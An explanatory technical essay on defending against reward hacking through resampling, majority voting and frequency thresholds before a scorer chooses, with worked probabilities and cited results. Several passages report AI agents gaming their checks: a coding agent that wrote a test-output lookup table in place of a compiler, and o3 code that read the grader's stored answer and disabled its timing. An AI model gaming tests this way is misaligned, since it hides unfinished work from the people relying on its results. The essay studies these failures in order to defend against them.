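# Consistency across resamples as a defense against outputs optimized for a score

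## What it means to optimize for a score and to check by resampling

A language model generates text partly at random, so the same request can produce a different answer each time. Developers use this variation by generating many answers and keeping the one that an automatic measure rates highest, or by training the model until it usually gives highly rated answers. No such measure captures exactly what the developer wants, and some answers rate highly because of a flaw in the measure. Consistency across resamples is one proposed defense. The developer repeats part of the process with something changed, such as a new random seed, a reworded prompt, different tests, or another evaluator, and accepts an answer only if the repeated process produces it again.

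### Policies, seeds and scorers

A language model writes one token, a word or a piece of a word, at a time. As Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain, the model computes a raw score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary and turns these scores into probabilities, and a decoder then draws one token with a pseudo-random number generator. The usual conversion is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

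where $T$ is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top few tokens, and temperature zero means, by convention, always taking the top one. Each token joins the text before the next draw, so one different draw early on can lead to a wholly different answer. Taken together, these draws define a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over whole outputs $y$ for a prompt $x$. Researchers call that distribution, and by extension the model, the policy.

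A seed is the number that starts the random number generator. The output is reproducible if the seed, model, prompt and numerical environment are all fixed. Hosted services seldom fix all of these, and according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a change in the order of computation can alter the random sequence even under a fixed seed. This makes exact replay harder but hardly matters when the goal is variation. Temperature matters more, because a temperature near zero removes most of the variation and makes agreement between runs nearly automatic. Outsiders cannot always set the temperature. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* lists it among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores.

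A scorer is whatever assigns the score that the developer optimizes. It may be a reward model (a network that predicts how much people would like an output), a judge model (a language model instructed to grade outputs), a set of tests, or a program that checks answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compares two ways of optimizing against a reward model. In best-of-N, the developer draws N outputs independently, scores each, and returns the highest-scoring one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents this procedure as an algorithm. In reinforcement learning, the developer adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring outputs become more probable.

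Best-of-N and reinforcement learning affect resampling very differently. If the policy produces an output with probability $p$, best-of-N selects that output with probability at most $Np$. Best-of-N doesn't change the policy, so a fresh single draw still produces the output with probability $p$. Reinforcement learning changes $p$ itself.

Both methods can optimize the score too far. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, state the usual aim as maximizing the expected score within a limit on KL divergence. This divergence measures how far the optimized policy has moved from the reference model, which is the policy before optimization. In the 2022 experiments, where a separate reward model stood in for true quality, quality rose roughly as the square root of the divergence and then declined while the optimized score kept climbing. Khalaf and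 colleagues prove that for best-of-N and some related methods, expected true quality has at most one turning point as optimization grows stronger. It may therefore improve throughout or worsen throughout. They call a rise followed by a fall reward hacking.

### Reward hacking

Most writers use the term more loosely than that. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) counts any behavior that satisfies an evaluation signal without fulfilling the intended task, whether or not it occurs during training. It helps to distinguish an exploit, which is a single output that scores high because of a flaw in the scorer, from reward hacking, which is the behavior of producing exploits, whether they come from a search or from training.

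A simple exploit is a program that returns the expected test outputs without computing them. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that built one when asked to write a C compiler. The agent could see one set of tests, and the researchers held back another. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results, and wrote a 2,900-line table that recognized each test program and printed its stored output. This "compiler" passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent selected the table because it used only the visible score. Running the visible tests again would not have exposed the exploit, because a lookup table scores the same 97%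 every time.

Such behavior is common in current systems. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites an audit by the software company Cursor of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a standard set of programming problems. The auditing model classified 63% of the successful solutions as retrieving a known answer instead of deriving one.

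Some researchers define a reward hack by what happens when conditions change. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) counts a response as a hack if it earns the reward while a loophole exists and loses it once the researchers remove the loophole. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), models receive a policy document under which any approach counts as a hack if it would fail on unseen inputs or in a different evaluation environment. By these definitions, an output is an exploit if its success is unstable under a changed scorer or changed inputs, but resampling with a new random seed changes neither.

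### Three sources of an undeserved score

Write the score of an output $y$ as

$$s(y) = q(y) + b(y) + \varepsilon$$

where $q$ is the score the output deserves, $b$ is an error that the scorer repeats whenever it sees this output, and $\varepsilon$ is an error that changes from one scoring to the next. An undeserved high score comes from a large $\varepsilon$ or from a large $b$.

The first case is noise. A judge model samples its grade much as the policy samples its answer, and a test may time out on one run and finish on the next. Choosing the output with the highest of many noisy scores tends to favor one whose score was raised by noise. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the prize. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes looking for such noise during training on coding tasks by searching groups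 of runs for inconsistent grades on identical or nearly identical code.

A rare exploit has a large $b$ and a small probability under the policy. Suppose the policy produces it once in 1,000 draws. Then 1,000 draws will contain it at least once with probability $1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$, and if the scorer ranks it first, best-of-N returns it. Real exploits can start out even rarer. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) searched 174,760 responses from a small model for 14 families of junk answers known to fool judge models, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". They found 19 instances, about one in 9,200 responses.

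A learned exploit has the same large $b$, but training has made it probable. Lyu and colleagues planted the junk answers in the model's fine-tuning data, at 0.3% to 4% per family, and then ran reinforcement learning against various judges. The model came to exploit the judge in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems. In three runs without planted answers, it did not do so within 300 training steps.

The same model's reward hacking can be rare on some tasks and learned on others. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a post from an organization that evaluates new AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 reward hacked in 0.7% of runs across a broad suite of software tasks. On one research-engineering task, o3 eventually did so in every run. Whether reward hacking is "rare" or "learned" therefore depends on both the policy and the prompt, and a low average rate gives little assurance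 about any particular task.

Manheim and Garrabrant's older classification covers the ways a measure fails once it becomes a target. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists its four variants as regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Noise fits under the regressional variant. The other three sort failures by why the measure goes wrong, whereas a resampling check depends on how often the policy produces the result.

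### Four things to redraw

A resample is a fresh draw of one part of the process with everything else held fixed. Four parts are open to this.

| What changes | What stays fixed | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The generation | Prompt, policy, test and evaluator | An output that the policy seldom produces |
| The wording of the prompt | The task, the policy and the means of scoring | An answer that depends on an accident of phrasing |
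| The test | The output itself | An output fitted to one particular test |
| The evaluator | The output and the task | Noise, if the same evaluator scores again; one evaluator's own flaw, if a different one does |

Redrawing the generation is the easiest of these to set up. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), researchers had models run the same data analysis ten times, found the most common output, and reported the agreement rate, which is the share of runs that matched it. Outputs with a high agreement rate can still be completely wrong. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), three models selected genes from statistical results almost identically on every run, but some of those stable selections had no genes in common with the correct list.

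Rewording the prompt is a broader test than changing the seed, provided the new wording doesn't change the task, for example by adding a requirement. Some exploits persist even when the prompt explicitly discourages them. METR ran o3 20 times on one optimization task under each of several prompts. In the table Rogero reprints, o3 planned to reward hack in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 70% when asked not to reward hack, and 95% when asked to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. With 20 runs per prompt, the difference between 80% and 95% is three runs, so the ordering means little, but the rate was high under all three of these prompts.

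Changing the test, unlike resampling, checks the same output again. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, asked models for a rule that separates eastbound from westbound trains, then checked the answer twice, the second time after renaming every train and car. A rule such as "trains with a red car go east" still holds after the renaming, but an answer that only lists train0 and train3 as eastbound fails. Such a list fails whether the policy produces it once in a thousand draws or every time.

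Evaluators can vary in several ways at once, and Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, works out what each kind of repetition buys. The data are simulated: three judge models grade 120 short texts under four wordings of the grading instructions, five times each. If a researcher averages over $n_w$ wordings, $n_m$ models and $n_r$ runs, the error left in the ranking of the texts is

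$$\sigma^2_{\text{error}} = \frac{\sigma^2_w}{n_w} + \frac{\sigma^2_m}{n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{wm}}{n_w n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_r}{n_w n_m n_r}$$

The first two terms come from wordings and models that rank the texts differently, the third from particular combinations of the two, and the last from run-to-run variation. Only the last shrinks with more runs. Kishore's values are 0.052, 0.154, 0.072 and 0.108, against a variance of 1.089 for the differences between texts that hold across all wordings and models. One grade has a reliability of $1.089/(1.089+0.386) = 0.74$. Five runs raise it to 0.78, and infinitely many would raise it only to 0.80, while four grades spread over two models and two wordings reach 0.88. Repeated runs alone would have shown agreement above 0.9, which overstates the reliability.

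Kishore also planted a bias in the simulation by making the judges give longer texts higher grades than human raters did. The bias did not show up in any of the reliability figures, because an error that all the judges make under all the wordings is included in the 1.089 and counted as signal.

### What counts as the same answer

An agreement rate needs a rule for when two outputs are the same. For a mathematics problem, the rule can be that the final numbers are equal. Free prose needs to be grouped by meaning, and for programs the natural rule is equal behavior on the same inputs. The choice of rule can change the rate a lot. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, had 11 models break instruction files into labeled parts, up to three times per file. The overlap between the labels from two runs averaged 0.22 on exact labels and 0.25 after the names were partly cleaned.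 Agreement on the number of parts, graded by how close the two counts were, was 0.70. With a threshold of 0.5, the same outputs would fail under both label rules but pass under the count rule.

A strict matching rule counts equivalent correct answers as different. Helff and colleagues point out that a correct logical rule can be written in many ways, since its author can reorder the conditions or rename the variables. Strict matching also separates exploits that use the same trick. Some of the models in their study listed the eastbound trains outright, while another disguised its list as a general rule whose conditions named individual cars. Lyu and colleagues have a more extreme case in random gibberish, whose instances share nothing except that the judge accepts them. Under exact matching, no two samples of gibberish agree, so a resampling check rejects them. If the rule compares final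 numbers, gibberish has none, and the result depends on whether the rule counts "no answer" as an answer, which a developer may never have considered.

A loose rule, by contrast, can count an honest output and a cheating one as agreeing. When METR asked o3 to write a fast routine for a graphics processor, o3 wrote code that searched the grader's memory for the correct result, which the grader had already computed, and returned it. The code also disabled the step the grader needed to measure the true running time. This code returns the same values as an honest routine, so a rule that compares only returned values would group the two together.

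### Stability as evidence

All of these checks measure stability. When is stability evidence that the output is good? Bayes' rule gives the condition. If an answer is either sound or an exploit, then seeing it come back multiplies the odds that it is sound by

$$\frac{P(\text{comes back} \mid \text{sound})}{P(\text{comes back} \mid \text{exploit})}$$

Suppose a sound answer comes back in 60% of fresh draws. If the policy produces an exploit only once in 1,000 draws, seeing the answer come back in one fresh draw multiplies the odds that the answer is sound rather than that exploit by 600. If the policy produces the exploit in 80% of draws, o3's rate on METR's optimization task, the factor is 0.75, so the repeat is slight evidence against the answer. The person running the check cannot tell from the repeat alone which factor applies.

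## Majority voting over repeated answers

The simplest use of repeated answers involves no scorer, so there is no score for an exploit to inflate. The developer asks the model the same question many times and returns the most common answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced this procedure as self-consistency. But a vote measures only how often the model gives an answer, and a model can give a wrong answer more often than the right one.

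### From many chains of reasoning to one answer

One of Wang and colleagues' examples asks how far apart two stops are on a 60-mile bike trip if the first is after 20 miles and the second is 15 miles before the end. The prompt contains worked examples that lead the model to write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its answer. When Google's PaLM-540B always took the most probable token, it computed 60 − 20 and answered 40. Two chains sampled at random both ended in 25. One subtracted 20 and 15 from 60, while the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20.

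A short program reads whatever follows "The answer is" in each chain, groups equal answers, and returns the largest group:

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}(a_i = a)$$

Here $a_i$ is the final answer of chain $i$, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}(a_i = a)$ is 1 when that answer equals $a$ and 0 otherwise. The program compares only the final answers, so two chains can agree without sharing any step. The answers must therefore be in a form that a program can compare, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that correct reasoning reaches the same answer by many routes, while mistakes lead to many different answers.

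With 40 samples per question, voting raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 improved from 60.1% to 78.0%. Five or ten samples usually brought most of the gain. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the length-normalized probability the model assigned to its reasoning chain, but PaLM-540B scored 74.1%, no better than with a plain count. These results are for 2022 models, and today's reasoning models make far fewer errors that voting could correct.

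### The vote finds the model's most probable answer

Let $p_j$ be the probability that one sample ends in answer $j$. As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its $p_j$, so voting tends to select the mode, the answer with the largest $p_j$, whether or not it is correct. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (Li and Long, 2026) describes voting as a "mode amplifier".

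The classical reason to expect the mode to be correct is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number $n$ of jurors choose between two verdicts, and each is right with probability $p$. The majority is right with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If each juror is correct with probability $p$, the probability $P_n$ that a majority of $n$ jurors is correct approaches 1 as the jury grows when $p > 1/2$, and 0 when $p < 1/2$. Convergence to 1 requires competence, meaning $p > 1/2$, and independence, meaning that one juror's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

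Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025) point out in *Certified Self-Consistency* that the theorem extends to more than two possible answers, with a weaker competence condition. The correct answer only has to be more probable than any other single answer. It can win reliably with a probability of 40% if the other 60% is spread thinly across many others. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, consider drawing nine votes from a pool of 20 answers, eight of them correct. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong answers are all the same, and 97.8% of the time if they are all different.

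Independence needs some care. Samples drawn from one prompt with separate seeds are independent, because no draw influences another. Across a whole benchmark they look correlated, since a question that misleads the model once will probably mislead it again. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, expresses the loss as an effective number of votes,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

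where $\rho$ is the average correlation between errors. At $\rho = 0.3$, eight votes are worth only 2.6. Nitarach tried to lower $\rho$ on 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems by giving the eight voters different problem-solving strategies, and no mixture reliably beat eight copies of the original prompt. Nitarach's explanation is that $\rho$ was already negative in all 19 cases where it was computable. That evidence is empty, because the formula behind those estimates reduces algebraically to $-1/(N-1)$ whatever the answers are. It gives −0.5 for three votes and −0.143 for eight, exactly the values that Nitarach reports.

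### Two questions worked through

Two hypothetical questions look almost equally hard if the model answers each once. On the "scattered" question, the correct answer has probability 0.4 and six wrong answers have 0.1 each. On the "trap" question, one wrong answer has probability 0.5, the correct answer has 0.3, and two other wrong answers have 0.1 each. Ties are broken at random.

For five votes on the scattered question, the calculation is short enough to follow by hand:

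- Three or more votes are correct with probability 0.317, and then the correct answer always wins.
- Exactly two are correct with probability 0.346. The correct answer then wins 76% of the time, counting its share of ties, which adds 0.264.
- One correct vote can win only through a five-way tie with four different wrong answers, which adds 0.014.

The total is 0.596. The same method gives the rest of the table.

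| Votes | Scattered question | Trap question | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 35% |
| 5 | 60% | 27% | 43% |
| 25 | 95% | 13% | 54% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 1% | 51% |

Voting raises the chance of a correct answer from 40% to near certainty on the scattered question, but leaves almost no chance of one on the trap question. The developer sees a clear winner in both cases. With 101 votes, the correct answer to the scattered question will get about 40% of the votes and the wrong answer to the trap question about 50%, so the wrong answer looks more secure.

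### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

The last column of the table rises to 54% and then falls toward 50%. It falls because, after 25 votes, accuracy on the scattered question can barely improve, while accuracy on the trap question can still drop a little.

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, found this pattern in real data when they asked GPT-3.5 to check 500 factual claims. As they increased the number of votes from 2 to 1,000, accuracy rose and then fell. On one of the claims where voting lowered accuracy, the model gave the correct verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong verdict 56% of the time.

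Their mathematical model has two possible answers per question. A share $\alpha$ of the questions are easy, with a probability $p_1$ above one half of a correct sample, and the rest are hard, with a probability $p_2$ below one half. Moving from an odd number $K$ of votes to $K+2$ raises average accuracy when the following expression is positive, and lowers it when it is negative:

$$\alpha(2p_1-1)\,[p_1(1-p_1)]^M-(1-\alpha)(1-2p_2)\,[p_2(1-p_2)]^M, \qquad M=\tfrac{K+1}{2}$$

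The left-hand term is the gain on easy questions and the right-hand term is the loss on hard ones. Both shrink as votes accumulate, but the term whose probability lies further from one half shrinks faster. If the easy questions are very easy and the hard ones only slightly hard, the gains run out first and accuracy turns down. Setting the expression to zero gives the approximate best number of votes:

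$$K^* = 2\,\frac{\log\left(\dfrac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\dfrac{2p_1-1}{1-2p_2}\right)}{\log\dfrac{p_2(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_1)}}$$

For an even mix with $p_1 = 0.85$ and $p_2 = 0.4$, the formula puts the best number of votes at about four. Direct calculation gives 62.5% accuracy with one vote, 64.6% with three, 64.5% with five and 63.9% with seven, and accuracy keeps falling toward 50% as more votes are added. Chen and colleagues' theorem about when accuracy starts to fall has its conditions mixed up, and would predict a steady rise in this example. The formula used here comes from their proof and gives the right result.

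Voting can also raise average accuracy while making a correct answer less likely on most questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 answers per question from each of two small non-reasoning models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B. But it made a correct answer less likely on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. The averages rose because large gains on a minority of questions, up to 70 points on a single question, outweighed the many losses.

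### How many votes are enough, and when to stop

The number of votes needed to find the mode depends mainly on $\delta$, the gap in probability between the mode and its closest rival. With $k$ possible answers, Cordero-Encinar and Duncan bound the chance that the vote misses the mode:

$$\Pr[\text{winner} \neq \text{mode}] \le (k-1)\,e^{-n\delta^2/2}$$

To keep this chance below $\varepsilon$, it is therefore enough to draw

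$$n \ge \frac{2}{\delta^2}\ln\frac{k-1}{\varepsilon}$$

samples. The scattered question has $k = 7$ and $\delta = 0.3$, so the formula asks for 107 votes to be 95% sure. That is cautious, since the exact calculation showed that 25 are enough. A sharper bound in the same work replaces each rival's term with $\left(1-(\sqrt{p_{\text{mode}}}-\sqrt{p_j})^2\right)^n$. For the scattered question this comes to $6 \times 0.9^n$, and 46 votes suffice. On the trap question, the simple formula asks for 205 votes, and what they buy is 95% assurance of returning the wrong answer.

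*Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) shows that the dependence on $\delta^2$ is not just an artifact of loose bounds. It constructs a case with two nearly equal answers in which $1/\delta^2$ samples still leave a substantial chance of picking the wrong one. Halving the gap $\delta$ therefore roughly quadruples the number of votes required, so settling a near-tie can take more samples than the answer is worth.

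Most questions don't need a large fixed number of votes, so developers often stop once one answer is far enough ahead. But the bounds above assume that the developer chose $n$ in advance, and checking after every vote gives many chances to stop on a lead that arose by luck. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's stopping rule accounts for this with a running measure of evidence that stays valid no matter when the developer checks it. In its basic form, the rule stops when the leader is convincingly ahead of both the runner-up and all the remaining answers combined. The scattered question would normally never satisfy that rule, because the leader's 0.4 is less than the remaining answers' combined 0.5. A more general form compares the leader with several rivals separately, and *CITE* (2026) tests only whether a chosen answer is the unique mode.

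Even simple stopping rules save many tokens. Li and Long stopped sampling Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K when one answer led by three votes, or after nine samples. This matched the accuracy of 17 votes with 21% of the tokens. Across 15 combinations of model and dataset, *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports 79.54% accuracy with adaptive sampling and a weighted vote, compared with 79.71% with 256 samples for every question. The adaptive method used 17.6% as many tokens. A stopping rule also saves tokens on the trap question, but it still returns the same wrong answer.

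### What voting adds to reasoning models

Reasoning models are trained to produce long chains of thought, and they now answer many benchmark questions correctly the first time. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, sampled Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 15 times on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Accuracy rose from 98% with one sample to 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15, at about 15 times the cost. On questions that require facts from several documents, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points from 20 samples, which is one more correct answer out of 250. Loo had another model pick the most consistent answer instead of counting votes, so these figures only approximate the results of plain majority voting.

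Majority voting can add only a few points to a model's score and still remove a large share of its errors. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) compared a single sample with a vote over eight on MATH-500, using four reasoning and four non-reasoning models. The reasoning models gained 1.1 points and the others 3.5, but voting removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups. On four other benchmarks, it removed 16% of the reasoning models' errors and 9% of the others'. Voting seems to work about as well on the errors reasoning models still make, but they gain fewer points because they make fewer errors.

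Althoubi also ran each of two sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning switched on and off, using the same weights, which rules out differences in training as an explanation. Reasoning reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct from 36.9% to 13.6%. On these problems, the spread of wrong answers decides the vote, and reasoning made two wrong samples more likely to give the same answer. The two effects roughly canceled out in overall accuracy. Weighting the votes by various signs of the model's confidence was not significantly better than a plain count in any of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark.

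### No score to exploit, and no way to recognize a correct minority

An exploit needs to appear only once to be selected under best-of-N, but majority voting selects it only if it appears more often than every other answer. If an exploit has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and another answer has a probability of 0.4, the exploit's chance of at least tying with that answer in 25 votes is below 2 in 100,000, by the sharper bound above. Drawing more samples makes a rare exploit more dangerous under best-of-N but less dangerous under voting. Voting also doesn't use a scorer to choose the answer, so a flaw in a scorer cannot affect the choice.

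This protection covers only the selection step. If earlier training against a flawed scorer has made an exploit the model's most probable answer, voting will return it almost every time. On the optimization task where METR found o3 planning to reward hack in 80% of runs, a vote over nine answers would select the exploit at least 98% of the time if the grouping rule treated the exploits as the same answer. The protection also weakens if the developer rewards the model for agreeing with the majority, because the vote count then becomes a score to optimize.

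Because majority voting ignores the quality of answers, it rejects a correct answer when a wrong one is more common. Li and Long drew nine answers to each MATH-500 problem from GPT-4.1 mini and from Qwen2.5-7B, neither of which is a reasoning model. For each model, a wrong answer outvoted a correct one on 6.6% of the problems. Drawing more answers would probably not correct these results, since extra samples mostly confirm the answer that already leads.

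*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) measured the loss from voting by comparing it with a hypothetical perfect selector, which picks a correct answer whenever the pool contains one. Qwen3-235B generated 12 candidates per problem. On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, voting got 36.7% right and the perfect selector got 56.7%, a difference of six problems. The figures on GPQA were 33.3% and 53.0%, but GPQA questions have four options, so some of the correct answers that voting missed were probably lucky guesses. Luck explains very little of the difference on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

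Nitarach's competition results show a similar gap for a reasoning model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solved an average of 39.3 of the 50 problems over 21 runs with eight votes per problem. With 20 attempts per problem, it answered about 45.5 of them correctly at least once. Part of the difference comes from the 12 additional attempts and the rest from correct answers that lost the vote.

Weighting the votes with a scorer can fail no matter how many samples the developer draws, even if the scorer is perfectly accurate, as *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proves. A common answer that deserves half marks can collect more weighted votes than a rare answer that deserves full marks. The paper instead uses frequency only to decide which answers are eligible, then has the scorer choose among them.

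## Requiring a minimum frequency before the scorer chooses

A frequency screen combines majority voting with best-of-N. The developer draws many samples, discards every answer that appears in less than a set fraction of them, and lets the scorer choose among the rest. An exploit that appears only once can then no longer be chosen, however high it scores.

### Five appearances in a thousand samples

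Suppose the developer draws 1,000 samples and keeps only answers that appear at least five times, which is a threshold of 0.005. An answer with probability $p$ passes with probability

$$1-\sum_{j=0}^{4}\binom{1000}{j}\,p^j(1-p)^{1000-j}$$

| Answer | Probability per sample | Appears at least once | Appears at least five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare exploit | 0.001 | 63% | 0.4% |
| Rare correct answer | 0.002 | 86% | 5% |
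| Answer exactly at the threshold | 0.005 | 99% | 56% |
| More common correct answer | 0.02 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

If the scorer ranks an exploit first, the screen cuts its chance of selection from 63% to 0.4%. A correct answer with probability 0.02 almost always passes, but the screen rejects one with probability 0.002 about 95% of the time, even though it is twice as common as the exploit.

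The threshold has to be a share of the samples rather than a fixed count. In 10,000 samples, the exploit would appear at least five times with 97% probability. A threshold of 50, the same share as five in 1,000, would almost always exclude the exploit, but it would also almost always exclude the correct answer whose probability is 0.002. Drawing more samples separates answers above the cutoff from those below it more reliably, but it doesn't help a correct answer whose probability is below the cutoff. And if training has raised an exploit's probability to 0.02, the exploit passes as easily as a correct answer would.

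### How frequency limits the scorer's error

A scorer that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong about rare answers, because they hardly affect the average. Di and colleagues build their algorithm, Best-of-Majority, on this fact:

1. Draw $N$ samples and compute each distinct answer's share of them.
2. Discard the answers whose share is below a threshold $\alpha$.
3. Score the rest and return the $k$ answers with the highest scores, or all of them if no more than $k$ remain.

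Here $k$ is the number of answers the developer may submit (ordinarily $k=1$), and the submission succeeds if any of them is correct.

Let $\hat r(y)$ be the score of answer $y$ and $r^*(y)$ the score it deserves, both between 0 and 1. The scorer's mean squared error on one prompt, averaged over the reference model's own answers, is

$$e^2=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\bigl(\hat r(y)-r^*(y)\bigr)^2$$

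No single term can be larger than the whole sum, so for every answer

$$|\hat r(y)-r^*(y)|\;\le\;\frac{e}{\sqrt{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}}$$

With $e=0.05$, the scorer can be off by at most 0.1 on an answer with probability 0.25, and by at most 0.5 on one with probability 0.01. For answers with probability 0.0025 or less, the bound allows an error of 1, the full range of the scores, so the scorer could give full marks to a worthless answer.

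To turn this into a guarantee about the chosen answer, Di and colleagues use the coverage coefficient $C^*$. When there is a single correct answer $y^*$, this is $1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^*)$, so a correct answer with probability 0.02 gives $C^*=50$. They set the threshold at $3/(4C^*)$, three quarters of the correct answer's probability, so that the correct answer normally survives. With enough samples, every survivor has a true probability of at least $1/(4C^*)$, and the scorer's error on it is at most $2e\sqrt{C^*}$. A wrong survivor can win only by scoring at least as high as the correct answer. The quality lost is then no more than the scorer's error on the winner plus its error on the correct answer, $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$. For $k=1$, the expected loss is at most

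$$\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}+2e\sqrt{C^*}+5C^*e^{-N/(32C^*)}$$

The last term, where $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, covers the chance that the sample misrepresents the true frequencies. It is very conservative. For $C^*=50$, it drops below 0.05 only after about 13,600 samples, although the correct answer already clears the threshold about 90% of the time with 1,000 samples.

The guarantee is weak when the scorer misjudges a frequent answer. If a wrong answer has probability 0.5 and receives full marks, $e^2$ is at least 0.5, and the bound allows an error of 1 on that answer. A developer might not notice, because measurements of a scorer's accuracy usually average over many prompts. If a scorer makes this mistake on one prompt in 100 and is perfect on the other 99, its mean squared error averages only 0.005. Despite this low average, the wrong answer passes the screen on the one bad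 prompt, and the scorer chooses it.

### The worst case for best-of-N

Di and colleagues also prove that best-of-N, like plain and weighted voting, may fail to improve with more samples. It can easily miss the correct answer if $N$ is smaller than $C^*$. For larger $N$, its worst-case loss grows in proportion to $e\sqrt{N}$ until it reaches a constant. In the proof, a wrong answer with a probability of roughly $4/N$ scores slightly higher than the correct one. When $N$ is larger, a rarer answer is still likely to turn up, and the scorer can be more wrong about a rarer answer without raising $e$. Each $N$ has its own worst-case scorer, so results with any one scorer don't necessarily keep getting worse as samples are added.

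With $N$ close to $C^*$, best-of-N does about as well in the worst case as the screen, apart from logarithmic factors. The screen's advantage is that extra samples do no harm. But the developer must now tune the threshold $\alpha$ instead of $N$, and the right $\alpha$ also depends on $C^*$, which the developer doesn't know and which differs from one question to the next.

### Results on mathematics problems

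Di and colleagues tested Best-of-Majority on MATH-500 with Qwen3-4B as the policy and AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, as the scorer. With 500 samples per problem and one answer submitted, the results were:

| Selection rule | Appearances required | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 1 | 83.6% |
| Threshold 0.003 | 2 | 86.0% |
| Threshold 0.005 | 3 | 86.8% |
| Threshold 0.015 | 8 | 87.4% |
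| Majority voting | Most frequent answer wins | 86.4% |

Requiring an answer to appear twice solved 12 more problems than best-of-N. The highest threshold solved 19 more than best-of-N but only five more than majority voting, so most of the gain on this benchmark came from ignoring rare answers.

The best-of-N baseline may also be weaker than usual. Di and colleagues give each answer the average score of all the samples that reached it, and they treat a threshold of zero as best-of-N. An answer that appears once keeps its only score, which may be high by luck, while averaging lowers a common answer's score below that of its best sample. Ordinary best-of-N would use the best sample's score.

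The scorer mattered more on the 2024 AIME, whose 30 problems are harder. Voting solved 11, best-of-N solved 16, and the screen solved between 15 and 17, depending on the threshold. As the number of samples grew from 100 to 2,000, best-of-N tended to get worse, while the screened version stayed about the same.

### Counting the winners of many small contests

*Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) selects an answer without setting an explicit frequency threshold. The method generates and scores $N$ outputs once, then draws $m$ of them at random, with replacement, and records the final answer of the highest-scoring one. It repeats this draw about 10,000 times and returns the answer recorded most often. The draws reuse the same outputs and scores, so they add almost no computation.

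If the outputs are ranked by score from the bottom, the output at rank $i$ wins a contest with probability

$$\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^m-\left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^m$$

Suppose one of 100 outputs is an exploit with the highest score, and each contest picks the highest-scoring of 10 outputs drawn at random. Best-of-N over all 100 would always return the exploit, but the exploit wins only 9.6% of the contests. If the five next-highest-scoring outputs all give the correct answer, that answer wins at least 37% of the contests and is chosen over the exploit.

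The contests have to be much smaller than the pool. With $m=100$ in this example, the exploit would appear in 63% of the contests and win all of those, so the method would return the same answer as best-of-N. With $m=1$, the method is plain majority voting.

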